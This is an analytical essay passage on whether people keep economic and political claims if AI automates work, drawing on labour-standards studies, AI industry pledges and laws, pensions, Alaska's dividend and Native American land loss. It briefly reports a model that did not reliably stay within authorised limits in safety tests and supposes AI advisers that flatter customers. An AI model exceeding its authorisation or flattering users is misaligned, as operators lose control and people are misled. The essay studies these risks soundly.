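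The ceilings may also have saved lives. Some provinces made city officials' promotions depend on safety as well, and reported deaths fell more in those provinces. The larger drop could reflect fewer actual deaths, better concealment, or both, and reported deaths alone can't show how much each contributed.

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) helps to separate the effects of competition from those of weak law enforcement. Workers at Chinese companies whose executives had political connections died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. The connections seem to have let these companies avoid costly safety measures. Competition would not explain this failure to enforce the law equally, since a well-connected company is under less pressure than its rivals. The gap was smaller in provinces where safety officials had to meet safety targets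 to be promoted.

A government can therefore use rivalry among officials to protect people or to harm them. China also set targets for births, and some officials met them by forcing women to have abortions or be sterilised. Rivalry made officials pursue the central government's goals harder, so whether people benefited depended on what those goals were and whether anyone could check the numbers officials reported.

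### Do countries undercut one another's workers?

Countries competing for factories might let employers treat workers badly, which could start a race to the bottom in labour standards.

Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati studied 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013). They found some evidence that a country's labour standards tend to fall when standards fall in other countries. It was strongest among countries whose standards were already weak, and clearer in how governments enforced labour laws than in the laws themselves. A government that wants investment can stop inspecting factories without asking parliament to change the law.

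Rich countries may also compete in this way. In another 2013 paper, *A Race to the Bottom?*, William Olney studied rules on dismissing workers in 26 OECD countries. American companies invested more in countries that weakened these rules, and governments seemed to respond to one another's changes.

Factors other than competition could partly explain both results. Governments facing the same recession might all relax their rules at once, and enthusiasm for deregulation can spread among ministers who aren't worried about losing factories. Olney's result on investment is more direct evidence, because it shows that a government had something to gain from relaxing its rules.

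*Racing to the Bottom or Climbing to the Top?* (2007), by Layna Mosley and Saika Uno, found that trade and foreign investment can have opposite effects on workers' rights to form unions and bargain. Across 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, those that received more foreign direct investment, in which foreign companies build or buy businesses, tended to respect these rights more, while those that traded more tended to respect them less. A company that builds its own factory may bring its practices with it and want skilled workers who stay, whereas one that buys shirts from the cheapest supplier has less reason to care how that supplier treats its workers.

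Brian Greenhill, Mosley and Aseem Prakash reported in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (2009) that developing countries had stronger labour laws when the countries they exported to had strong ones. The effect was again weaker on actual labour practices than on laws.

Pressure from customers has sometimes improved pay. In the 1990s, campaigners accused Nike, Adidas and Reebok of using sweatshops in Indonesia. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010) that wages rose much more in the factories the campaigns targeted than in others. Profits fell and some small factories closed, but the study found no significant loss of jobs overall, which suggests that the factories could have paid more before the campaigns.

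The collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh in April 2013 had several of these causes. It killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers making clothes for foreign brands. Cracks had appeared the day before, and a bank in the building sent its staff home, but factory managers ordered their workers back. Competition for orders gave the managers a reason to keep production going. But the owner had added floors without proper permission, which effective inspectors would have stopped. And few of the workers could afford to refuse the order to return.

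Afterwards, more than 200 brands signed a legally binding agreement with unions. The agreement funded independent inspections and required factories to make repairs. Because so many brands signed, a factory couldn't easily avoid the cost of repairs by switching to another buyer. But the agreement mainly covered fire and building safety, and Bangladeshi wages remained among the lowest of any major clothing exporter.

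On the whole, countries seem to undercut one another on labour standards, most clearly where workers are already badly protected, but there is no general collapse. Standards have held up better where rich customers or organised workers could put pressure on firms, and both kinds of pressure would weaken under full automation. But a country whose factories employed no people would have no reason to compete by lowering factory labour standards. It might instead compete for data centres by offering cheap land, water and electricity that its residents also need.

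### AI companies under pressure

AI developers are the firms whose conduct matters most to Duvenaud's prediction. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that competition, profit and speed pull these companies away from safety and ethics. They think an AI system built in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth too, possibly at humanity's expense. They want governments to treat AI as a common resource and try to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits.

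O'Neill and colleagues assume that growth and human welfare conflict more than the cases above suggest. Profit-seeking nursing homes spent more on patients when patients could choose between homes. The argument is stronger when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, as in many of the dangers they describe. For example, a company's customers may be happy with a powerful model that someone else uses to attack a hospital's computers.

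Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has openly made its caution depend on its rivals. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

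There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's condition that it must pause only if it has a significant lead. If several companies have similar models and only one stops, customers can buy from the others and the public is hardly safer. But an honest emissions-testing station could use the same argument to justify passing a dirty car, since the driver could go to another station. If three companies with equally good models all adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to pause however dangerous the models became, because none would have a significant lead.

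This is good evidence that rivalry can weaken a company's commitments, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed, because a company can still pause after dropping its promise to do so.

OpenAI was more cautious a few months later, when it shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). In the tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had strong rivals and presumably gave up revenue, so competition evidently doesn't force companies to release everything they build.

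But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. A business that asks it to tidy a database doesn't want it to change the payroll. OpenAI could have withheld it to protect its own customers and reputation. Duvenaud's claim concerns models that do exactly what their operators want. A company would find it harder to hold back a model that worked perfectly and pleased its customers, even if it put a million other people out of work.

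### Promises and laws

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to police themselves, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

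The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An outside auditor could still be useful, since the public and rival companies know little about what happens inside a laboratory. But if one company cut its controls to launch a model sooner, the others could only complain or do the same. Several leading AI companies are Chinese, and none of those signed.

Some American states have passed laws that bind companies. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Each law applies to every large developer operating in its state, so a careful company doesn't put itself at a disadvantage by obeying it.

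The two laws mainly address poor information. Neither requires a company to get the state's permission before it trains a more powerful model. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very small compared with the billions that a leading company spends on data centres. If a company expected to lose an important contract by reporting an incident, the threat of a fine alone might not be enough to make it report.

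Rivalry between countries has also affected how governments treat AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order described the United States as racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and said that companies needed freedom from burdensome regulation to win. Milner and Solstad's model predicts this kind of response from a government that fears its rivals.

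But the federal government had other reasons to oppose the laws. AI companies and their investors had lobbied against differing state rules, which are expensive to follow whether or not China is catching up. An official can cite a foreign rival to justify a policy that mainly helps domestic companies, so the order can't show how much of the pressure came from abroad.

Congress had rejected the same argument earlier that year. A measure in a budget bill would have discouraged states from regulating AI for up to ten years, and supporters said that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Governors, parents' groups and musicians campaigned against the measure, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators needed the campaigners' votes, so the campaigners did not have to threaten a strike.

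The state laws that survived mostly cover accidents and misuse. A company that published every document California and New York require could sell machines that replaced a state's workers, police and officials without breaking either law.

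## Whether people's claims would last without work

People who lost their jobs to machines would still have their property, their votes and whatever the law entitled them to. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that these would protect at least some of them. For most of the argument, he assumes that AI systems do what their owners want.

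### The case that claims would last

If AI systems can't own property or earn wages, the income that now goes to workers will go to the owners of machines, land and firms. Those owners are people, so humans would still receive all the income. The owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because an AI system could choose their investments, as a fund manager does today.

Davidson thinks people would still do well if AI systems did earn wages. Anyone with enough chips could run more copies of a capable system, and the copies would compete for work until their pay barely covered the cost of running them, leaving them little to save. If some systems earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

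He also sees no reason why competition would lead to machines owning capital, because a firm whose human owner never interferes can grow as fast as one without a human owner.

Whether owners keep their share of the world's capital depends on their returns and spending. In a hypothetical example, total capital grows by 30% a year, compounded continuously, because nearly all its income is reinvested.

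| Owner's yearly return | Yearly spending, as a share of wealth | Wealth after 30 years | Share of all capital, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 8,100 times as much | 100% |
| 30% | 3% | 3,300 times as much | 41% |
| 28% | 3% | 1,800 times as much | 22% |
| 10% | 3% | 8 times as much | 0.1% |

The owner in the last row is eight times richer but has lost almost all influence over the economy. A good AI adviser could prevent most of that loss by finding the same investments as everyone else's advisers.

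AI systems could also represent people in politics. Few citizens have time to read a bill or follow what a ministry does, but an AI system could do both cheaply and tell each person how it would affect them. Davidson thinks this could solve many of the problems of supervising an automated government.

The people in charge would have such advisers too. Davidson doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they all lost control, despite their advisers' warnings. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so each would have a reason to keep agreements. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite obedient AI is about a tenth as likely as either a few people taking nearly all power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

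But this argument applies only to people who own capital, and Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much. If a few thousand families kept all the capital, humans would still control the economy, but Duvenaud would be right about nearly everyone else.

Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the income. People would then have their own capital and wouldn't depend on politicians to approve a new payment every year. Several groups have lived on property or entitlements without working, or after losing their place in the economy, and their experience gives some idea of how long such an arrangement might last.

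### Pensioners

Retired people are the largest of these groups. Public pensions cost OECD countries about 8% of output on average, up from between 6% and 7% in 2000. People over 65 have incomes of nearly 90% of the population average, although they can't strike and governments rarely need them as soldiers or officials.

Retired people's votes may not explain why states pay them pensions. In *Social Security and Democracy* (2002), the economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared pension programmes across countries, looking closely at countries in South America and southern Europe with very different political histories. Spending depended on how rich a country was and how old its people were. Democracies spent no more than similar non-democracies, and perhaps slightly less.

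Governments evidently pay pensions without having to win elections, which should encourage anyone who expects people to lose their political influence. But this doesn't show that governments would pay people they had never needed. Even in a dictatorship, pensions are part of what workers get for working, and they also relieve workers of supporting their parents. Full automation would remove both reasons to pay.

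Sala-i-Martin had proposed another reason in a 1996 paper, arguing that pensions pay older people to leave their jobs because younger, more skilled colleagues are more productive without them. On this theory, a growth-oriented state might pay people to stay out of the way of its machines, but it would have to do this only if it couldn't simply shut people out. And a firm can refuse to hire people without paying them anything.

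Being close to power also helps people keep their claims. In 1981, Chile's military government moved new workers from state pensions to private accounts, whose value depended on investments, but the armed forces kept their old state pensions.

Even a government that intends to pay people can fail to do so. In 1996, the Russian state was collecting too little tax and paid millions of pensions months late. The economists Robert Jensen and Kaspar Richter found that affected pensioners' incomes fell by about a quarter and the men among them became more likely to die over the next two years.

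### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaskans receive a yearly payment simply for living in the state. In 1976, as oil companies prepared to pump from a huge field on the Arctic coast, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a permanent fund. The government may invest this money but can't spend it. Governor Jay Hammond wanted residents to receive some of the earnings, partly so they would defend the fund against politicians.

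The state sent out the first payments, of $1,000, in 1982. The legislature had planned to pay long-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against newcomers, so every resident, including children, received the same amount.

For more than thirty years, the state calculated the dividend from the fund's recent earnings. In 1999, politicians asked voters whether the government could spend some of those earnings, and 83% said no. The oil price fell in 2014, and the state ran short of money. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money set aside for the dividend, and residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000.

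After a state senator and two former senators sued, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature had to approve the dividend each year and didn't have to follow the formula. The legislature hasn't paid the full amount since. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled since then.

Alaskans could vote throughout, and cutting the dividend was unpopular. But the alternatives were to cut public services further or to bring back the income tax that the state had abolished in 1980. Economists at the University of Alaska found that cutting the dividend would hurt poor families most, while richer residents would have paid a larger share of an income tax.

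The fund has survived and is worth more than $80 billion, because politicians can't spend its principal without another vote to amend the constitution. But only an ordinary law protected the dividend. If a government wanted to share AI wealth with its citizens through a similar fund, it would therefore matter a great deal whether the constitution guaranteed the payments as well as the fund.

### The English aristocracy

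Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy to show how owners can miss out on growth. He told 80,000 Hours that before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned all the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs. Yet they shared little in the new wealth and, as far as he understood, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

Historians give a different account of the first hundred years of industrialisation, when landowners' rents rose because growing towns needed more food. Many landowners also had coal under their fields or land where builders wanted to put houses. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry his coal towards Manchester, and a marquess built the first large dock at Cardiff. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that more than half of Britain's wealthiest men were landowners until about 1880.

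The large losses came later, and industrial rivals caused only some of them. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap grain from North America, and rents fell sharply in the wheat-growing counties. Parliament introduced a heavier inheritance tax in 1894 and raised its top rate to 40% in 1919, and many families sold their estates. The House of Lords, where aristocrats sat by right of birth, lost its veto over most laws in 1911.

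Duvenaud is right that the aristocracy's share of national wealth shrank. The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up more than half of Britain's wealth in 1700 but less than a tenth by 1910. Absolute losses varied much more. Families who owned only wheat fields often did badly, while the Dukes of Westminster, who owned much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, are still among the richest people in Britain. By one estimate, the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30% of England.

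The example supports Davidson's hope in one respect, since an aristocrat with a good adviser and diversified investments could have kept up with the economy. Jan Kulveit, one of Duvenaud's co-authors, replied to Davidson that it's hard to invest in a whole economy while technology is transforming it, because many of the firms that will matter don't exist yet or don't sell shares.

In another respect, obedient machines would threaten owners less than Victorian workers did. Aristocrats lost much of their wealth to taxes after most working men gained the vote, and those taxes could help pay for things the workers needed. Machines that did only what their owners wanted would not press for such taxes.

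Kulveit and Duvenaud also use the British monarchy as an example. The tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say over it. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes objected that English kings had hardly lost power gradually. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and James. The royal family lost influence but stayed very rich, because it kept palaces, land and an income.

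### Native American land

Many Native Americans lost land that treaties had guaranteed them. In 1887, Congress passed the Dawes Act, which allowed the government to divide land that tribes held in common. The head of a family typically received 160 acres and a single adult 80. The government could then buy whatever was left and open it to settlers.

Many supporters thought private property would help Native Americans prosper. To protect them from swindlers, the act held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it and states couldn't tax it. But some members of a House committee had warned in 1880 that the real purpose of an earlier version was to get the land, and that doing this in the name of humanity made it worse.

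The protections weakened one at a time. In 1902, Congress let heirs sell land they had inherited. In 1903, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe. The treaty in that case required three-quarters of the tribe's men to agree before the tribe gave up land. From 1906, officials could end the trust early for anyone they judged competent, and some did so without the owner's consent. The owner then had full title but also owed tax. Many owners had little cash and lost their land when they couldn't pay, or sold it to people who cheated them.

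Native American land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the allotment policy. The government had declared most of the lost land surplus, but about 27 million acres had belonged to individual owners. Not until 1924 were all Native Americans citizens, and some states kept many of them from voting for decades afterward.

The Osage of Oklahoma did better for a time because they kept the minerals under their land in common and divided the income equally. When companies found large oil deposits there, the Osage became some of the richest people in the world. Congress then decided that many of them couldn't manage their own money, and local courts appointed white guardians, some of whom stole from them. In the 1920s, killers murdered at least two dozen Osage people, in several cases to inherit their shares. The tribe still holds the minerals, though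 outsiders own about a quarter of the shares in the income.

### Why some claims lasted longer

| Group | Political strength | Legal protection | What others gained by taking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners in rich countries | Many voters, and most workers expect to retire | Mostly ordinary laws | Lower taxes | Spending grew |
| Alaskans | All adult citizens can vote | The constitution protects the fund but not the dividend | Money for services without a new tax | The fund grew and the dividend shrank |
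| English aristocrats | Few, but they long dominated Parliament | Secure title to land | Tax revenue | They lost much of their wealth slowly, and some stayed very rich |
| Native Americans | Few, and many couldn't vote | Treaties and land held in trust | Farmland and oil | They lost about two-thirds of their land in 47 years |

Four cases are too few to separate the causes precisely, but they show that legal title is weak protection for people without power. Congress and the courts could reinterpret a treaty, whereas the aristocrats helped write the laws that protected their land. Valuable property made matters worse for people who couldn't defend it, as oil did for the Osage.

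Pensioners seem safest because most other people have a stake in pensions. A worker who votes to cut pensions will probably receive less in old age and may have to support a parent now. The owner of a data centre would have much less personal reason to support people without capital, unless the owner had relatives among them or feared losing their own capital.

People also tended to keep property longer when nobody could sell it. Alaskans can't sell their part of the fund, and the Osage kept their minerals as a tribe. Individual Native Americans lost much of their land soon after officials let them sell it. Davidson's plan to let people spend only the income from their endowments would therefore be sensible. But it depends on a restriction like the Dawes Act's 25-year trust period, which Congress and officials removed well before it was due to end.

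People under full automation would start from a much stronger position than Native Americans did in 1887, with large numbers, human leaders and, in many countries, the vote. But all four groups lived in societies where most adults still worked and governments had to take account of those workers. Nobody has seen how long people's claims last when almost nobody's work is needed.

### Who would own the machines

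Capital is very unevenly distributed. In 2022, about 58% of American families owned shares, mostly through retirement accounts, and half of those families held less than $52,000 in shares. At a 5% return, $52,000 would provide $2,600 a year. The richest tenth of families owned nearly 90% of all shares. In poor countries, most people own no shares.

Ordinary people may also be unable to buy the most valuable assets. Duvenaud pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that an average person who expected AI to be the next big thing couldn't directly buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, because both were private in August 2025. American rules generally let people invest directly in private companies only if they earn more than $200,000 a year or have a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. These rules exist partly to protect small investors from fraud, and nobody designed them to exclude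 most people from the gains of AI.

Small investors aren't shut out completely. In 2025 anyone could buy shares in Alphabet and Amazon, which both owned part of Anthropic, or in Microsoft, which owned part of OpenAI. A government could also easily change the rules. But small investors miss out if a company's value rises enormously before it sells shares to the public, and the table of invented returns shows how quickly a lower return reduces an owner's share.

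If people could no longer earn a living by working, losing their savings would be much more serious than it is today. Duvenaud says people now feel fairly secure because they could lose all their money and rebuild by working. A family that lost its capital in a fraud or a bad investment might never recover. Suppose one family in twenty lost everything each decade and had no way to get more capital. After a century, about 40% of families would have none, even if they had all started equal and no government had taken anything from them.

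Owners would still need the state to enforce their rights. Kulveit argues that property would come to depend more heavily on the state, but Davidson replies that it already depends on the state completely. He is right that nobody can own shares without courts, but the state could come to have less reason to protect owners. Today a government that seizes a factory may lose the skill and effort of the people who run it, and it discourages others from building one. If machines made all the decisions, a government could take the dividends of people who did nothing but own shares, and the factories would keep running.

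### Living on transfers

People without capital would need regular payments from the government. Duvenaud expects competition over these payments to consume politics, and compares the people competing to "a bunch of baby birds cheeping". When people work, one person can usually get richer without making others poorer. If everyone lived on a fixed sum divided among them, any group that won more would leave less for the rest.

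He worries that this would threaten the liberal habit of letting other people live as they like. A government that divided the money by need or merit would have to decide whose way of life deserved support, and each group would have a reason to argue that others deserved less, though they could still all benefit by persuading the government to increase the total. But he also warns against attacking liberalism while it still works well.

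Alaska's experience partly supports him. The dividend has dominated the state's politics for much of the past decade. In 2018, Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising full dividends. The next year he made deep budget cuts, including more than $100 million from the state university, and opponents began a campaign to remove him from office. When he called legislators to a special session in his home town of Wasilla, most of them met in the state capital instead.

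But Alaska's law gives every resident the same dividend, so Alaskans haven't divided into groups that each demand more than the others. They argue over how much to spend on dividends and how much on schools, roads and police. A basic income with the same rule could avoid some of the conflict Duvenaud expects, although some people, such as disabled people, would have good reasons to ask for more.

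Duvenaud predicts that governments will curb protest once many people have time to do it all day. Retired people offer a test of this because they already have the time. In the United States, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24, but few retired people spend their days protesting.

People without work may protest when their income is under threat. In Argentina, President Javier Milei vetoed pension increases in 2024 and 2025, and pensioners protested outside Congress every Wednesday. The government had introduced strict rules against blocking streets, and police repeatedly used tear gas and rubber bullets on the protesters. This fits Duvenaud's prediction, though Milei was trying to balance the budget and pensioners were free to vote against him.

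### If AI systems gain rights

The case for human ownership would weaken if AI systems could own property themselves. Duvenaud thinks that once AI systems are the most productive members of society, the law can't go on denying them legal personhood, the status that lets people and companies own things and go to court. He expects some people to support them. When OpenAI tried to withdraw its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought it back.

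He thinks people who have lost their place in the economy may gain most by campaigning for AI rights, much as the heads of technology companies already gain by allying themselves with AI. Those who defended human interests would seem backward. He suggests it could eventually become effectively illegal to argue for "speciesist" policies, which favour humans because they are human.

Lawmakers have so far moved to deny AI systems legal personhood. Idaho passed a law doing so in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. A later legislature could repeal either law, but AI systems can't vote for legislators who would do it.

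Lawyers also have practical reasons to give AI systems a limited form of legal status. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so a court may not be able to tell which one caused a harm. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by people but run by AI systems. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and a secure digital certificate would link every action to the company and its owners.

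Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to restrain AI systems. They don't argue that these systems are conscious or deserve rights. An AI system needs money and computing power for almost anything it tries to do, so it will have a reason to avoid breaking the law if a court can take those resources away.

They accept that A-corps could end up controlling much of the economy, but argue that without A-corps, the profits of automation might go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. These taxes might reduce output less than taxes on people, because AI systems may not want time off. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical industries, or let them grow only if they had a record of behaving well.

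This is a reasonable answer while voters control the government, but it relies on the political influence that Duvenaud expects people to lose. The owners' share could also shrink under the proposal. Arbel and colleagues suggest an owner might pay the AI systems a kind of salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. They also expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt. If companies that let their AI managers keep more also grew faster, owners who took most of the profits would gradually fall behind.

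Machines might also persuade people to give up their claims. Kulveit argues that whoever produces most of a society's culture shapes what its people want, even if the people have all the money. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepted that this had happened to the French court, which read Voltaire although he attacked its privileges. Few writers on the court's side were as witty. But AI could make good writing so cheap that groups defending human interests would need only about 1% of all AI output to produce work as entertaining as their opponents'.

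People also may not use loyal advisers, even if they are available. Davidson imagines that companies might find that customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, and gradually stop offering ones that warn them about the future. He isn't convinced this would happen, because an AI system has to be accurate wherever customers can check it, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects.

### People who fight back

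Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that predictions of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence leads to another but leave out the resistance that could slow or reverse the process. They mention revolution only briefly and assume that an automated security force would prevent it.

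Jedlička expects people to organise once they believe AI threatens them, even if it has not yet caused much harm. They could then change the technology's course before it became powerful enough to replace everyone. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden social change caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. It might divide people who depend on the AI industry from those the industry has pushed aside. He points to early signs such as writers' strikes and hunger strikes against AI development, and notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be good at organising.

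He also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers and might soften the loss of jobs, while China's government has tighter control over companies and protest. Citizens could therefore lose their influence in some countries but not in others. This is a fair criticism of accounts that predict the same result everywhere, but competition between countries could still put pressure on the more generous ones.

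His historical examples show how uncertain resistance is. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. In 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots. Courts had 19 rioters hanged and sent about 500 to Australia.

Yet the Swing Riots may have changed British politics. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places near the riots were more likely to elect members of Parliament who supported reform. Those members helped pass the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more middle-class men the vote. Most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

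If resistance can win lasting protection, people would do best to fight for it while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička doesn't claim that they will succeed. He says that a government might suppress a revolt and become stronger, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt began.

### A small income forever

Duvenaud accepts that people might keep collecting a small share of the income machines generate forever. He told 80,000 Hours that property rights may survive, and that once people had lost political power and settled for a small part of the economy, there might be little pressure to take more from them.

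Even a tiny share of a far larger economy would be ample if people divided it roughly evenly and could still afford land and energy.

Duvenaud compares people in this position to a useless head of state who nominally owns a vast economy but doesn't understand it or make any decisions. Such people could live very well for as long as whoever ran the machines honoured their claim.
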